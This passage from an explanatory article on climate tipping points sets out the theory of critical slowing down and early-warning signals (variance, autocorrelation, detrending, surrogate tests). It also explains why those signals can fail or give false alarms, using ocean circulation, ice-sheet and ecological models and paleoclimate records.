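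Tipping therefore depends on how far the warming overshoots, how long the overshoot lasts and the final temperature. Slow elements can tolerate a temporary overshoot if it is short enough and the final temperature is low enough. The 2022 team thought that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets might still survive if warming returned below 1.5 °C within an uncertain period, probably decades. Since such estimates depend on several poorly known quantities, *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* uses about 11,000 combinations of settings for each temperature path, in a model that links the two ice sheets, the AMOC and the Amazon. The share of runs in which something tips gives an estimate of the risk, but not of when tipping would happen.

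Fast elements leave much less time to bring temperatures back down, so the peak temperature matters most for them. A few hot years can kill a reef, and cooling the planet decades later would not bring the same corals back.

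## Why should fluctuations change as a threshold comes near?

The fluctuations of an ice sheet or an ocean current may show how stable it is today, which an estimate of its threshold in degrees does not. Near a bifurcation, the system recovers more slowly from disturbances, which changes both the size and the timing of its fluctuations. These changes can be derived from one short equation.

### One equation with noise

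Let y be a small displacement from a stable state, which shrinks at the recovery rate α. Adding the weather as random forcing, as Hasselmann did, gives

dy = −α y dt + σ dW

The term dW is the random push during a short time dt. It averages zero, its square averages dt, and it does not depend on earlier pushes. The constant σ is the strength of the noise.

After a time dt, the displacement is y(1 − α dt) + σ dW. To find the variance v, the average of y², we square this and average over all the weather that might have occurred. The cross term between y and dW averages zero because the push does not depend on y. Dropping the tiny terms in dt² leaves

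dv/dt = −2αv + σ²

The noise adds variance at a constant rate, and recovery removes it faster the more there is. The two balance when

v = σ²/(2α)

If the recovery rate halves, the variance doubles.

The timing follows in the same way. Over an interval Δ, recovery shrinks a displacement by the factor e^(−αΔ), while the weather adds something unrelated to it. If we measure the system at intervals of Δ, each value is therefore a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise e:

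yₙ₊₁ = φyₙ + eₙ, with φ = e^(−αΔ)

Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), and φ is its lag-1 autocorrelation. As α falls to zero, φ rises to 1, and each value becomes almost a repeat of the one before.

Rearranging the formula as α = −ln φ/Δ gives the recovery rate α from the autocorrelation φ and the time between measurements Δ. If yearly measurements have an autocorrelation of 0.9, the recovery rate is 0.105 per year, and a disturbance fades to about a third of its size in 9.5 years. Measurements of the same system every five years would have an autocorrelation of 0.59, so an autocorrelation means little unless the time between measurements is also known.

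### Why both signals should rise together

Variance and autocorrelation depend on the same recovery rate. Eliminating α from the two formulas gives

v = −σ²Δ/(2 ln φ)

For a fixed noise strength and spacing, v increases whenever φ does. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking*, compared the variance with the correlation time 1/α. Their ratio is σ²/2, which is constant if the noise strength is. They concluded that a rise in only one of the two cannot count as a sign of an approaching tipping point. The variance could stay level while α halves only if σ² also halved, which would be an odd coincidence.

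*Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) points out that rising variance, rising autocorrelation and a shift towards slower fluctuations are not automatically independent evidence of an approaching threshold. A researcher who finds all three in one record has mostly measured the same thing three times. Comparing them still helps to check whether the noise has changed. If the weather becomes stormier, the noise amplitude σ and the variance rise, but the autocorrelation φ does not change.

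The rule that variance and autocorrelation must both rise applies to perfect measurements and may fail in a short record. The power of the fluctuations at angular frequency ω is σ²/(α² + ω²). The value of α hardly affects fast fluctuations, but the power of the slowest is σ²/α², which grows a hundredfold when α falls from 1 to 0.1. Nearly all the extra variance is therefore in slow swings, and a short window contains only part of each swing. The same fall in α raises the true variance tenfold, from 0.5σ² to 5σ², but it raises the average variance measured within windows of 20 time units less than fivefold, from 0.45σ² to 2.2σ².

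*Robustness of variance and autocorrelation* (2012) describes this underestimate in ecological data. In its analyses, autocorrelation always rose towards a critical transition, while variance sometimes fell. Ditlevsen and Johnsen got a different result when they simulated Landau's magnet with a = −1 and b = 1, moving the field steadily to its threshold over 900 time units. With windows of 100 units, the rise in variance was easier to distinguish from chance variation than the rise in autocorrelation.

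These results are compatible. The magnet starts with a recovery time of half a unit, so each window was much longer than the recovery time and captured almost all the variance. For a system that takes decades or centuries to recover, windows that long relative to the recovery time rarely exist, and autocorrelation is probably a safer indicator than variance.

### How the signal grows on the way

How early the signals appear depends on the type of bifurcation. Near a fold, as in Stommel's ocean, the displacement u from the fold obeys du/dt = u² − d, where d is the remaining distance to the threshold. At the stable state, u = −√d, the slope of the right-hand side is −2√d, so the recovery rate is α = 2√d and falls as the square root of the remaining distance.

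In Stommel's ocean model, d = 0.25 − f, so this becomes the earlier formula α = √(1 − 4f). The table shows the resulting signals for measurements one time unit apart.

| Freshwater forcing f | Share of the way to the threshold | Recovery rate α | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5σ² |
| 0.16 | 64% | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.83σ² |
| 0.24 | 96% | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.5σ² |
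| 0.2475 | 99% | 0.1 | 0.90 | 5σ² |

The variance rises by two thirds over the first 64 per cent of the approach and doubles between 96 and 99 per cent. The autocorrelation rises more evenly because it cannot exceed 1, but it still gains more between 64 and 96 per cent than over the first 64 per cent. An observer who sees only the first half of the approach would have to detect a rise in autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.49.

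Fluctuations may tip the system before it reaches the last few per cent of the approach to the threshold, where the signal is strongest. In this model the distance between the stable and unstable states is α, and the typical size of a fluctuation is σ/√(2α), so as α falls the gap closes and the fluctuations grow. With σ = 0.1, a fluctuation three times the typical size reaches the unstable state once f is 0.218, when the autocorrelation has risen only to 0.70. With σ = 0.01, this happens at f = 0.2485, when the autocorrelation is 0.93. The warning is therefore much clearer when the noise is weak.

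The variance stays finite at a threshold, although the formula σ²/(2α) implies that it becomes infinite. Surovyatkina (2005), in *Prebifurcation noise amplification and noise-dependent hysteresis as indicators of bifurcations*, showed that the variance levels off once the fluctuations are too large for the linear approximation behind the formula. In Landau's magnet at its critical temperature, with b = 1 and σ = 0.1, the variance is about 0.048, roughly what the formula gives for a recovery rate of 0.1. At lower recovery rates, the formula overstates the variance.

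Surovyatkina also found that the variance grows less if the control parameter changes quickly. According to the equation for dv/dt, the variance approaches its new balance at the rate 2α, so it takes longer to adjust as the threshold nears. If the parameter jumped straight to the threshold, the variance would not rise beforehand.

At a Hopf bifurcation, a steady state gives way to an oscillation. Just before the threshold, the system recovers from a disturbance through oscillations that slowly die away, and its recovery rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the threshold. In Catherine Nicolis's model of sea ice and ocean temperature, for example, the recovery rate is (1 − b)/2, where the feedback parameter b is 1 at the threshold. Halfway from b = 0 to the threshold, the recovery rate has fallen by half, compared with 29 per cent at a fold.

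The variance therefore gives an earlier warning of a Hopf bifurcation, but the autocorrelation can mislead. For an oscillation with decay rate α and angular frequency ω, the autocorrelation between measurements a time Δ apart is roughly e^(−αΔ) cos(ωΔ), which tends to cos(ωΔ) instead of 1 as the threshold nears. If the measurements are a quarter of a period apart, it is zero however close the threshold is. Du Plessis and colleagues note that a single AR(1) equation cannot represent such a system. A researcher has to fit at least two variables together, which takes more data.

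The type of bifurcation matters even more for a forecast of where the threshold lies. If the forcing rises steadily, the square of the recovery rate α falls in a straight line towards a fold, while α falls in a straight line towards a Hopf bifurcation. If a forecaster measures recovery rates of 0.82 and 0.60 in Stommel's ocean, at f = 0.08 and f = 0.16, a straight line through their squares correctly puts the threshold at 0.25. A straight line through the rates puts it at 0.37, about 50% too high. This early, the fluctuations of one slow variable give little help in choosing between the two lines, so the forecaster has to rely on knowledge of the system's feedbacks.

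### From rotifers to the Atlantic

Physicists were familiar with critical slowing down long before anyone looked for it in the climate. In 1984 the ecologist Christian Wissel derived a general law for how recovery times lengthen near a threshold. He proposed finding the threshold by extrapolation and tested the idea in preliminary harvesting experiments on rotifers, microscopic aquatic animals. In the same decade the physicist Kurt Wiesenfeld studied how random fluctuations grow before a bifurcation, which Surovyatkina calls a "noisy precursor".

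In 2003, Thomas Kleinen, Hermann Held and Gerhard Petschel-Held applied the idea to the Atlantic, proposing that the spectrum of the overturning's fluctuations should change as its threshold nears. They showed this only for simple box models with very long records. Held and Kleinen tried a method that needs less data in *Detection of climate system bifurcations by degenerate fingerprinting* (2004). They used CLIMBER-2, a simplified climate model that averages each ocean basin from west to east.

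The first problem is choosing what to measure. An ocean has many modes, and only one of them, the critical mode, slows down at a fold. Any measured quantity mixes that mode with others. Suppose short-lived weather initially accounts for 95 per cent of a quantity's variance and the critical mode for 5 per cent. If the critical mode's recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.2, its own variance rises fivefold, but the total rises by only 20 per cent and the lag-1 autocorrelation reaches just 0.17. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) states more generally that autocorrelation gives warning of tipping only if the chosen quantity strongly reflects the critical mode.

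Held and Kleinen used the theory to estimate the critical mode. Close to the threshold, this mode fluctuates most, so the pattern with the largest variance should resemble it. In a model run close to the threshold, they found the spatial pattern (the leading empirical orthogonal function) that accounted for the largest share of the variance in Atlantic salinity. For every run, they calculated how strongly the salinity matched this pattern at each time. This gave one time series per run, which they treated as the order parameter.

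The method's name, degenerate fingerprinting, refers to the search for human influence on the climate, in which researchers look for a pattern that differs as much as possible from natural fluctuations. Held and Kleinen instead had to look at the largest natural fluctuation, because in their method it is the signal.

They also averaged the series over steps of 50 years. The step has to be long enough for the other modes to fade and short enough that the critical mode still depends on its previous value. They then fitted the AR(1) equation and kept only those runs in which φ was positive and the leftover noise looked random and normally distributed.

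### What the recovery rate added

Held and Kleinen first asked whether the recovery rate could show how far the model's circulation was from collapse. They ran the model for 5,000 years at each of six levels of freshwater forcing and repeated this with two other settings for how strongly the ocean mixes heat and salt. The strength of this mixing affects the threshold, but it is not well known from observations. A circulation of about 15 sverdrups, close to the best estimate for the real Atlantic, could be near its threshold with one setting and far from it with another.

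The recovery rate depended much less on the mixing. It is also known to be zero at the threshold, whereas the strength at which the circulation collapses differs between settings. They calculated that measuring the recovery rate from a 10,000-year record would cut the uncertainty about the distance to the threshold by a factor of two to six.

That record was hypothetical, and the calculation allowed only for its limited length, not for errors in reconstructing past salinity from sediments. With one of the alternative mixing settings, the recovery rate did not come as close to zero near the threshold, because Held and Kleinen had derived the salinity pattern from the standard setting. A real ocean would differ from the model in more than its mixing.

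The second test was a single run in which carbon dioxide rose from 280 to 800 parts per million over 50,000 years, slowly enough for the deep ocean to keep up. The warming increased the flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic, and the circulation collapsed after about 39,000 years. Until then its strength declined in almost a straight line, with no sign of a coming jump. The autocorrelation, calculated in a moving window of 5,000 years, rose noisily towards 1. They fitted a straight line to it and extended the line to 1 to estimate when the circulation would collapse. The actual time of collapse fell within the estimate's 95 per cent error range.

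The success depended on favourable conditions. Autocorrelation should rise at an increasing rate as a fold approaches, so a straight line fitted to early values tends to predict the collapse too late. The data were too noisy to distinguish this curve from a straight line, because a 5,000-year window contains only 100 steps of 50 years, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 at φ = 0.9.

Held and Kleinen turned this kind of error into a formula for the necessary length of record. The standard error of the recovery rate is about √(2α/T), where T is the length of the record. To keep the relative error below δα/α, the record must satisfy

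T > (2/α)(δα/α)⁻²

For a recovery time 1/α of 100 years, an error of 20 per cent requires a record of 200 × 25 = 5,000 years, and an error of 10 per cent requires 20,000 years. The record must be longer near the threshold because the recovery time is longer there. At φ = 0.9, the model's recovery time was about 500 years, so even 10,000 years of data would leave an error of about 32 per cent.

When Held and Kleinen wrote, published estimates of the real circulation's recovery time ranged from about 10 to 1,000 years. Estimating it to within 20 per cent would therefore take between 500 and 50,000 years of data. Direct measurements began in 2004 and cover 22 years. Even if the recovery time were 10 years, an estimate from that record would have an error of about 95 per cent.

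They also pointed out that the recovery rate is useful even if there is no threshold. Suppose the forcing rises steadily for 40 years and then stops rising, and the circulation is measured only during the last 20. If the circulation recovers slowly, most of its response is still to come when the forcing stops rising. The eventual change is about 4/(3αT) times the change observed, where α is the recovery rate and T is the 20 years of measurement. With a recovery time of 100 years, a measured weakening of 1 sverdrup would imply an eventual weakening of nearly 7 sverdrups.

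### The usual procedure

Later researchers turned this analysis into a procedure that needs only a time series. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) demonstrated it in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, using simulated data with a known threshold. Their model describes a resource, such as pasture, that grows while being grazed. They raised the grazing rate from 1 to about 2.68 over 1,000 time steps, crossing the threshold at 2.60, and the resource collapsed at about step 970.

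The record used for the analysis must end before the transition, because the jump would raise both signals. Its values must also be evenly spaced in time. Filling gaps by interpolation is risky because an interpolated value resembles its neighbours and so adds false autocorrelation.

The time interval between data values also matters. Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012), in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, analysed a simulated collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation in GENIE-2, a model whose atmosphere produces its own weather. In yearly values, the autocorrelation rose or fell depending on the settings of the analysis, because year-to-year weather hid the slower behaviour of the ocean. In five-year averages, the autocorrelation rose consistently. Averaging over 10 or 20 years weakened the result slightly, because fewer values remained.

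The next step, detrending, removes the slow drift of the stable state. A series that drifts upward has low values next to low values and high next to high, which raises the measured autocorrelation even if the system recovers instantly. Dakos and colleagues subtracted a smoothed version of the series, a moving average that gives the most weight to nearby points, with a width, or bandwidth, of 10 per cent of the record. If the bandwidth is too narrow, the smoothed curve follows the fluctuations, and subtracting it removes them too. If it is too wide, some of the drift remains.

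Thompson and Sieber, in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010), state the condition behind these choices. The forcing must change much more slowly than the critical mode recovers, and the critical mode must recover much more slowly than all the others. The bandwidth can then be set between the first two time scales and the data spacing between the last two. Very close to the threshold the condition always fails, because the recovery rate falls below the rate at which the forcing drifts.

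The researcher then slides a window along the detrended series and calculates the autocorrelation and variance at each position. Dakos and colleagues used a window of half the record, or 485 points. A longer window gives steadier estimates but fewer separate ones, and it combines periods with different recovery rates.

To summarise the trend, they used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of values in a series. It is the number of pairs in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. The series 0.50, 0.55, 0.53, 0.60 has six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A series that always rises has τ = 1. In the grazing example, τ for the autocorrelation was 0.94.

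Neighbouring windows share all but one of their points, so the estimates vary smoothly from one window to the next and often give a high τ by chance. The usual significance tables for τ are calculated for independent values, so using them here would produce many false alarms.

For this reason researchers compare the result with surrogate series, which are artificial records that resemble the real one but have no trend in stability. Dakos and colleagues fitted a stationary linear model to the detrended data, generated 1,000 series from it and calculated τ for each in the same way. The P value is the share of surrogates with a trend at least as strong as the real one. It was 0.001 or less for the autocorrelation. For the standard deviation it was 0.073, above the conventional limit of 0.05, even though the data were nearly 1,000 evenly spaced observations of a system that was approaching a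 fold.

Other methods make surrogates by randomising the timing of the fluctuations at each frequency while keeping their strength, or by cutting the record into blocks and reshuffling them. Du Plessis and colleagues caution that the choice of method is not trivial, and that the first may be unsuitable for records with gaps.

The last step is to repeat the analysis with other windows and bandwidths, because a researcher who tries many settings and reports only one can usually find a trend. Dakos and colleagues varied the window from 25 to 75 per cent of the record. When Lenton, Livina and colleagues did the same for Held and Kleinen's CLIMBER-2 run, the trends stayed positive throughout, with an average τ of 0.64 for autocorrelation and 0.79 for variance.

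They relied on the indicator's trend rather than its level, partly because the level depends on how frequent the measurements are. A related indicator, which they had calibrated to reach 1 at the threshold, passed 1 before the simulated circulation collapsed. This weakens Held and Kleinen's hope of reading the distance to a threshold from the indicator's level. A rising trend that passes the surrogate test is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test does not identify the cause. Noise that becomes more persistent can raise both signals in a system with no threshold.

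## When does the warning fail?

The argument for early-warning signals depends on conditions that researchers often leave unstated. Du Plessis and colleagues list four:

- Tipping comes from a slow passage through a bifurcation, where a steady state loses its stability.
- The noise is simple and weak.
- The data are good enough, and frequent enough, to show the recovery rate.
- The system is close enough to the threshold for the simplest equation to describe it, and the forcing changes slowly in a consistent direction.

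When a condition fails, the system may tip without a signal (a missed alarm), or a signal may appear but no tipping follows (a false alarm). Du Plessis and colleagues add that it is often unclear how to check whether a real system meets the conditions.

### Noise can tip a stable system

When Ditlevsen and Johnsen slowly moved the field of Landau's magnet to its threshold under weak noise (σ = 0.1), both signals rose, and the magnetisation jumped shortly before the threshold. In a second simulation, they held the field at zero, raised σ to 0.25 and waited until noise alone carried the magnet over the hill. Neither signal rose in the last 900 time units before this jump, because the valley had not changed and the recovery rate stayed at 2.

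Kramers's formula gives an average wait of about 13,000 time units for the second case. The chance of a jump within the next 900 units is therefore about 7 per cent, however long the magnet has already gone without jumping. A forecaster who knows the height of the hill and the strength of the noise can calculate this risk but not when the jump will happen. With σ = 0.1 and no field, the average wait would be about 10²² time units.

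More violent weather raises the variance but not the autocorrelation, and it can make tipping more likely even when no bifurcation is approaching. If the noise strength σ rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the variance grows by 44 per cent and the average wait before tipping falls from about 13,000 to 1,100 time units.

Noise-induced tipping should produce jumps at irregular intervals and without signals beforehand, so a record with many past jumps can help to identify it. Ditlevsen and Johnsen concluded from a Greenland ice core that noise had caused the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. But Hummel, Boers and Rypdal (2025) compared several cores in *Inconclusive early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores* and found no clear answer.

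Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, propose calculating the recovery rate and the risk of escape separately. They calculate the recovery rate by following the system only while it stays near its present state, and the risk of escape from how often it leaves and where it goes. The two quantities change at different speeds near a fold. In Stommel's ocean, when the distance to the threshold shrinks to a quarter, the recovery rate halves but the barrier to escape falls to an eighth of its height. The autocorrelation of a long record mixes recovery with escape, since a system that occasionally jumps between two states stays correlated with its past for a long time even if it recovers quickly within each.

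### Forcing can be too fast to follow

In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) introduced the distinction between bifurcation-, noise- and rate-induced tipping, and stressed that a real event can combine them. In rate-induced tipping, the stable state moves too fast for the system to follow.

Their simplest example of rate-induced tipping is

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

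where λ is the control parameter and μ is a positive constant. For any fixed λ, there is a stable state at x = −λ − √μ and an unstable one at x = −λ + √μ. Changing λ shifts both states by the same amount. The recovery rate is always 2√μ, so no value of λ is a threshold.

Now let λ rise at a constant rate r. We can measure the system's position relative to the moving states by y = x + λ, which gives

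dy/dt = y² − (μ − r)

This is the equation of a fold, with μ − r as the remaining distance to the threshold. The system follows its stable state with a lag if r is below μ, and runs away from it if r is above μ. With μ = 1 and r = 0.75, for example, the recovery rate is 1 instead of 2.

Whether a warning appears depends on how the speed r changes. If r rises slowly towards 1, the recovery rate falls to zero and the usual signals appear. If r jumps from 0 to 1.1, the recovery rate stays at 2 until the jump, so there is no warning, and x then runs away within about nine time units. Ashwin and colleagues therefore expect the usual methods to work in some cases of steady drift. They see no general reason for these methods to work in rate-induced or noise-induced tipping, since neither requires a loss of stability.

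They also produced all three kinds of tipping in Fraedrich's model of a planet with a single temperature. Slowly dimming the sunlight removed the warm state, and random fluctuations pushed the planet out of it when the sunlight was constant. In the third experiment, they changed how the planet's reflectivity depends on temperature. With their settings, this moves the warm state from about 18 to 30 °C and the unstable state below it from about 8 to 20 °C. The unstable state is then warmer than the planet's original temperature, so a planet that warms too slowly ends up on the cold side of the unstable state.

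Most of the change (from 10 to 90 per cent) took 24.4 years in a run that stayed warm and 23.1 years in one that tipped. The recovery rate, calculated at fixed settings, is about 0.04 per year at the start and slightly higher at the end, so by this measure the planet would have appeared to be becoming slightly more stable.

Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, tested the recovery rate in a simple model that divides the ocean into boxes. The flow of fresh water into the Atlantic increased for 100 years, stayed constant for 300 and decreased for 200. It never crossed the threshold at which a slow increase would cause collapse. Without noise, the AMOC survived, but it collapsed if the constant period lasted 400 years. With noise, some runs collapsed even with the shorter period. The researchers tested how well each indicator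 distinguished 100 runs that collapsed from 100 that did not. The recovery rate did no better than chance while the forcing lasted, and worse than chance once it had ended.

They propose instead measuring the system's distance from a moving boundary between the states from which the AMOC will survive the rest of the forcing and those from which it will collapse. They find this boundary by running the model backwards from the end of the forcing. The distance also did no better than chance after 100 years, but it separated the two groups almost perfectly by year 400, when the fresh water was only starting to decrease. The saltiness of the northern Atlantic did nearly as well, but only if the researchers chose the best cut-off for each moment. For the distance, a fixed cut-off of zero was nearly as good as the best one.

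The calculation requires the system's equations, its present state and the future forcing. For the real climate, it could therefore give a forecast for a particular emissions path, but the forecast would be only as good as the model used.

### The signal can come after the threshold

Even when a bifurcation causes the tipping, the forcing may pass the threshold before the warning signals become clear. Lohmann simulated a fold with weak noise (σ = 0.05), in which the distance to the threshold fell steadily from 1 to −1 over 15 time units, and calculated the variance and autocorrelation across 10,000 runs at each moment. The variance did not grow sharply, and the autocorrelation did not approach 1, until long after the system had passed the threshold, shortly before it tipped.

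The delay occurs because the system lags behind its stable state. We calculate from Lohmann's equation that the recovery rate is about 0.75 when the forcing passes the threshold, compared with 2 at the start. The variance is then only about 2.3 times its starting value, while the formula for slow forcing, σ²/(2α), would give an infinite value. The recovery rate reaches zero about 2 time units later, and the system runs away 2.6 units after that.

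An observer of the real climate has one record instead of 10,000. Lohmann therefore also estimated the signals from each run separately, in a sliding window of 2 time units, and averaged the results. Even after subtracting the exact trend, which no observer would know, the signals rose far less than they did across the whole set of runs. Subtracting a straight line fitted within each window reduced the rise further, because it also removed some of the slow fluctuations that carry the signal.

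At the start of this experiment, the recovery time was half a time unit, so the forcing took 15 recovery times to bring the system to the threshold. For an ocean circulation with a recovery time of 100 years, the same approach would take 1,500 years. Greenhouse gases are changing the climate faster than that, over one or two centuries.

If the recovery time is known, a researcher can check for this problem by comparing it with the time over which the forcing changes. One proposed fix is to fit a model with changing stability to the whole record, which avoids the need to split it into windows. Lohmann objects that this hides the uncertainty in the assumed equation and forcing path. Even if the signal comes late, there may still be time to reverse a short overshoot.

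### Signals can appear without a threshold

Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, studied the grazing model that Dakos and colleagues had used to demonstrate the standard procedure:

dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1)

In a model of grazed vegetation, K is the most vegetation the land can support and c is the grazing rate. With K = 10, the vegetation collapses at a fold when c reaches 2.60. With K = 2, it declines smoothly as grazing increases and returns when grazing decreases. In simulations, the variance and autocorrelation rose in both cases, though less steeply when K = 2.

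An observer who sees the recovery rate halve cannot tell from that alone whether a collapse will follow. Without grazing, the rate is 1 for both K = 10 and K = 2. With K = 10, it falls to 0.5 at c = 1.93, about three quarters of the way to the collapse, and then continues to zero. With K = 2, it falls to 0.5 at c = 1 and then rises again.

Kéfi and colleagues found the same warning signals before an oscillation began and before a population declined continuously to extinction. They conclude that the signals show growing sensitivity to disturbance, whatever kind of change lies ahead. The system's state may help distinguish these cases, since a population close to continuous extinction is already small, and damped oscillations often appear before a lasting one. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, call for better tests of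 whether a tipping point exists, beyond the signals themselves.

Physical changes can also slow recovery in a system that is not approaching any threshold. In *False alarms*, Wagner and Eisenman (2015) warmed a model planet until its Arctic lost its summer sea ice. The ice disappeared smoothly, without a bifurcation, but the autocorrelation of its September area rose. They attribute the rise to open water's higher heat capacity, which lengthens the surface temperature's recovery time from about one year with ice to five years without it. In yearly data, the slower recovery raises the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.82. The higher heat capacity also cuts the variance to a fifth, because the same weather changes the temperature less.

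Requiring both signals to rise together would have prevented this false alarm, but not another that Wagner and Eisenman describe. A cooling planet radiates less additional heat for each degree of warming, so its temperature recovers more slowly after a disturbance. Cooling from 15 to −15 °C lowers the recovery rate by about 28 per cent and raises the variance by 39 per cent. The autocorrelation also rises, although the model has no threshold above absolute zero. In the same study, both signals correctly warned of a real threshold when the planet cooled towards complete freezing. A researcher therefore needs other evidence about the physics to tell the two cases apart.

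The noise can also change. The usual derivation assumes white noise, in which each random push is independent of the last. Real weather has some persistence, which makes it red noise. Suppose that the pushes themselves fade at a rate β. The autocorrelation of the system is then

φ = (αe^(−βΔ) − βe^(−αΔ)) / (α − β)

as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, derive. Take α = 1 and measurements one time unit apart. If the weather becomes more persistent, so that β falls from 2 to 0.5, φ rises from 0.60 to 0.85. The variance doubles if the pushes keep the same typical size. A researcher who assumed white noise would conclude that the recovery rate had fallen to a third of its value, when it had not changed at all.

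We can estimate α and β together from a record of the system alone, but we can't tell which rate belongs to the weather, because the formula stays the same if we exchange them. A separate record of the weather could settle this. Lohmann reports that researchers have adapted the warning signals to many kinds of noise, and argues that they now need to find out which kind suits each part of the climate.

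Lohmann also lists changes in data quality and availability among the problems. Such changes can create a false warning. Suppose half the early values in a record are missing at random and the gaps are filled with the long-term average. If the true autocorrelation is 0.8, the early record has an autocorrelation of only 0.4 and half the true variance. As the gaps disappear, both signals double even though the system's stability stays the same. To check for this, a researcher can simulate a system of constant stability, give its record the same gaps and fillings, and see whether the trend appears there too.

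### The measured quantity may not show the slowing

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen study an observer who measures a mixture of two modes, a critical one that slows near the threshold and a stable one. In the linear theory, the mixture's variance still goes to infinity at the threshold and its autocorrelation to 1, but the stable mode can hide the rise until very late.

Suppose that an observer raises the alarm when the variance is 50 per cent above its starting value. Near a fold, this happens at different distances depending on how much of the initial variance comes from the stable mode:

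| Share of initial variance from the stable mode | Share of the way to the threshold at the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 56% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 95% | 99% |

An observer who mistakes the mixture for the critical mode will also underestimate the danger. In the second row, the system has covered 75 per cent of the distance, but the observer would calculate 56 per cent. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore warn that the absence of a signal does not show that a system is far from a threshold.

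Some quantities do not show the slowing. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen find that in a system with inertia, such as a heavy ball rolling in Landau's valley, the variance of the position grows as the system nears the threshold, while the variance of the speed stays constant. A record of speeds would therefore give no warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that the common signals can be absent in fairly simple ecological models, and explained this by the directions in which the system's disturbances fade. They add that researchers often do not know enough about a threshold to choose the right quantity until after the collapse.

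The reverse can also happen, with a measured quantity fluctuating more although every recovery rate stays the same. Consider two variables:

dx/dt = −x + κy + noise

dy/dt = −2y + noise

Disturbances in this system fade at rates of 1 and 2, whatever the value of κ. Raising κ from 0 to 10 passes more of the fluctuations of y to x, so the variance of x grows almost eighteenfold and its lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.59. Chekroun and Lucarini describe a stronger case, in which the variance grows about a thousandfold and the autocorrelation reaches 0.9997 without any loss of stability.

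They propose an index to expose such false alarms. For a single measured variable with noise of strength σ, it is

N = 2αv/σ²

Here α is the recovery rate of the slowest mode and v is the measured variance. In the one-variable equation behind the usual signals, v = σ²/(2α), so N is 1. Chekroun and Lucarini prove that N cannot exceed 1 in systems that move on a potential landscape like Landau's, even with many variables. In the two-variable example, N reaches 17.7 at κ = 10, so the variance is much too large for slow recovery alone to explain. Calculating N requires a good estimate of α, which is hard to get from a short record.

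Researchers have proposed several ways to choose a better quantity to monitor. One is to measure something directly involved in the suspected feedback, though this is only as reliable as the understanding of that feedback. Another is to use a climate model to find the unstable state between the present state and the collapsed one, and choose the quantities that stand out most there, because the largest fluctuations tend to lead towards that state. A third is to estimate the slowest mode from records of many variables.

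Lohmann notes that the unstable states are difficult to compute and may differ between models. A quantity that clearly distinguishes the present state from the collapsed one may still be a poor early-warning indicator. In several climate models, for example, the strength of the AMOC gives no warning of its collapse.

### The size and direction of the change

Even when a researcher has measured the right quantity, ruled out false alarms and found a real approach to a fold, the signals do not show how large the change will be. The only parameter in the equation near the fold, du/dt = u² − d, is the distance to the threshold, d. Where the system ends up depends on its dynamics farther from the fold.

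In Landau's model of a magnet, the relative slowing before the fold is the same whether the drop in magnetisation is large or small. The drop is √(3|a|/b), which is 1.73 when a = −1 and b = 1, but only 0.17 when a = −0.01 and b is unchanged. In both cases, the recovery rate, as a share of its initial value, falls to zero along the same curve if we express the field as a share of its threshold value.

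When a system has several alternative states, it is also uncertain which one it will tip into. Lohmann gives the example of a simple AMOC model with two northern regions where water can sink, one in the west and one in the east. If cooling and freshwater input are both stronger in the same region, the circulation has an intermediate state in which sinking has stopped in only one region. If cooling is stronger in one region and freshwater input is larger in the other, there are two such states.

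A state may also have a threshold on each side. As the forcing moves the system away from one and towards the other, recovery first speeds up and then slows down. A time window that includes this turn could show no trend, so a researcher looking for a steady trend would need to know where the turn occurs.

To tell the possible outcomes apart, researchers need to know which fluctuations grow before each one. A model of the two sinking regions could show, for instance, whether fluctuations grow only in the west before a partial collapse, and researchers could then look for that pattern in observations. They would also have to establish that the real ocean has the same alternative states as the model.

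## Have the signals appeared before known abrupt changes?

Researchers cannot wait for an ocean circulation to collapse to test early-warning signals, so they have looked for the signals in records of past abrupt changes, mostly in ice cores and sea-floor sediment. More recently they have also studied lakes and beehives, where they can see how often a signal appears without a collapse.

One of the first tests concerned the end of the last ice age. The Greenland temperature record was too short for Held and Kleinen's method, so Livina and Lenton (2007), in *A modified method for detecting incipient bifurcations in a dynamical system*, measured how far a series wanders from its local trend in short and long windows. If a system recovers slowly, the wandering grows faster as the windows lengthen. Their measure correctly anticipated a collapse of the Atlantic circulation in a climate model. It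 also detected the change from glacial to warm conditions in the Greenland record, although a single past event could be a coincidence.

### Eight ancient shifts

Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, looked for slowing down before eight abrupt climate shifts. The oldest took place about 34 million years ago, when ice caps formed on an Earth that had none. Four were the ends of ice ages, recorded in Antarctic ice. Two more, from the last thaw, were the Bølling–Allerød warming and the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold relapse that lasted many centuries. The most recent was North Africa's change from savanna with scattered lakes to desert, about 5,000 years ago.

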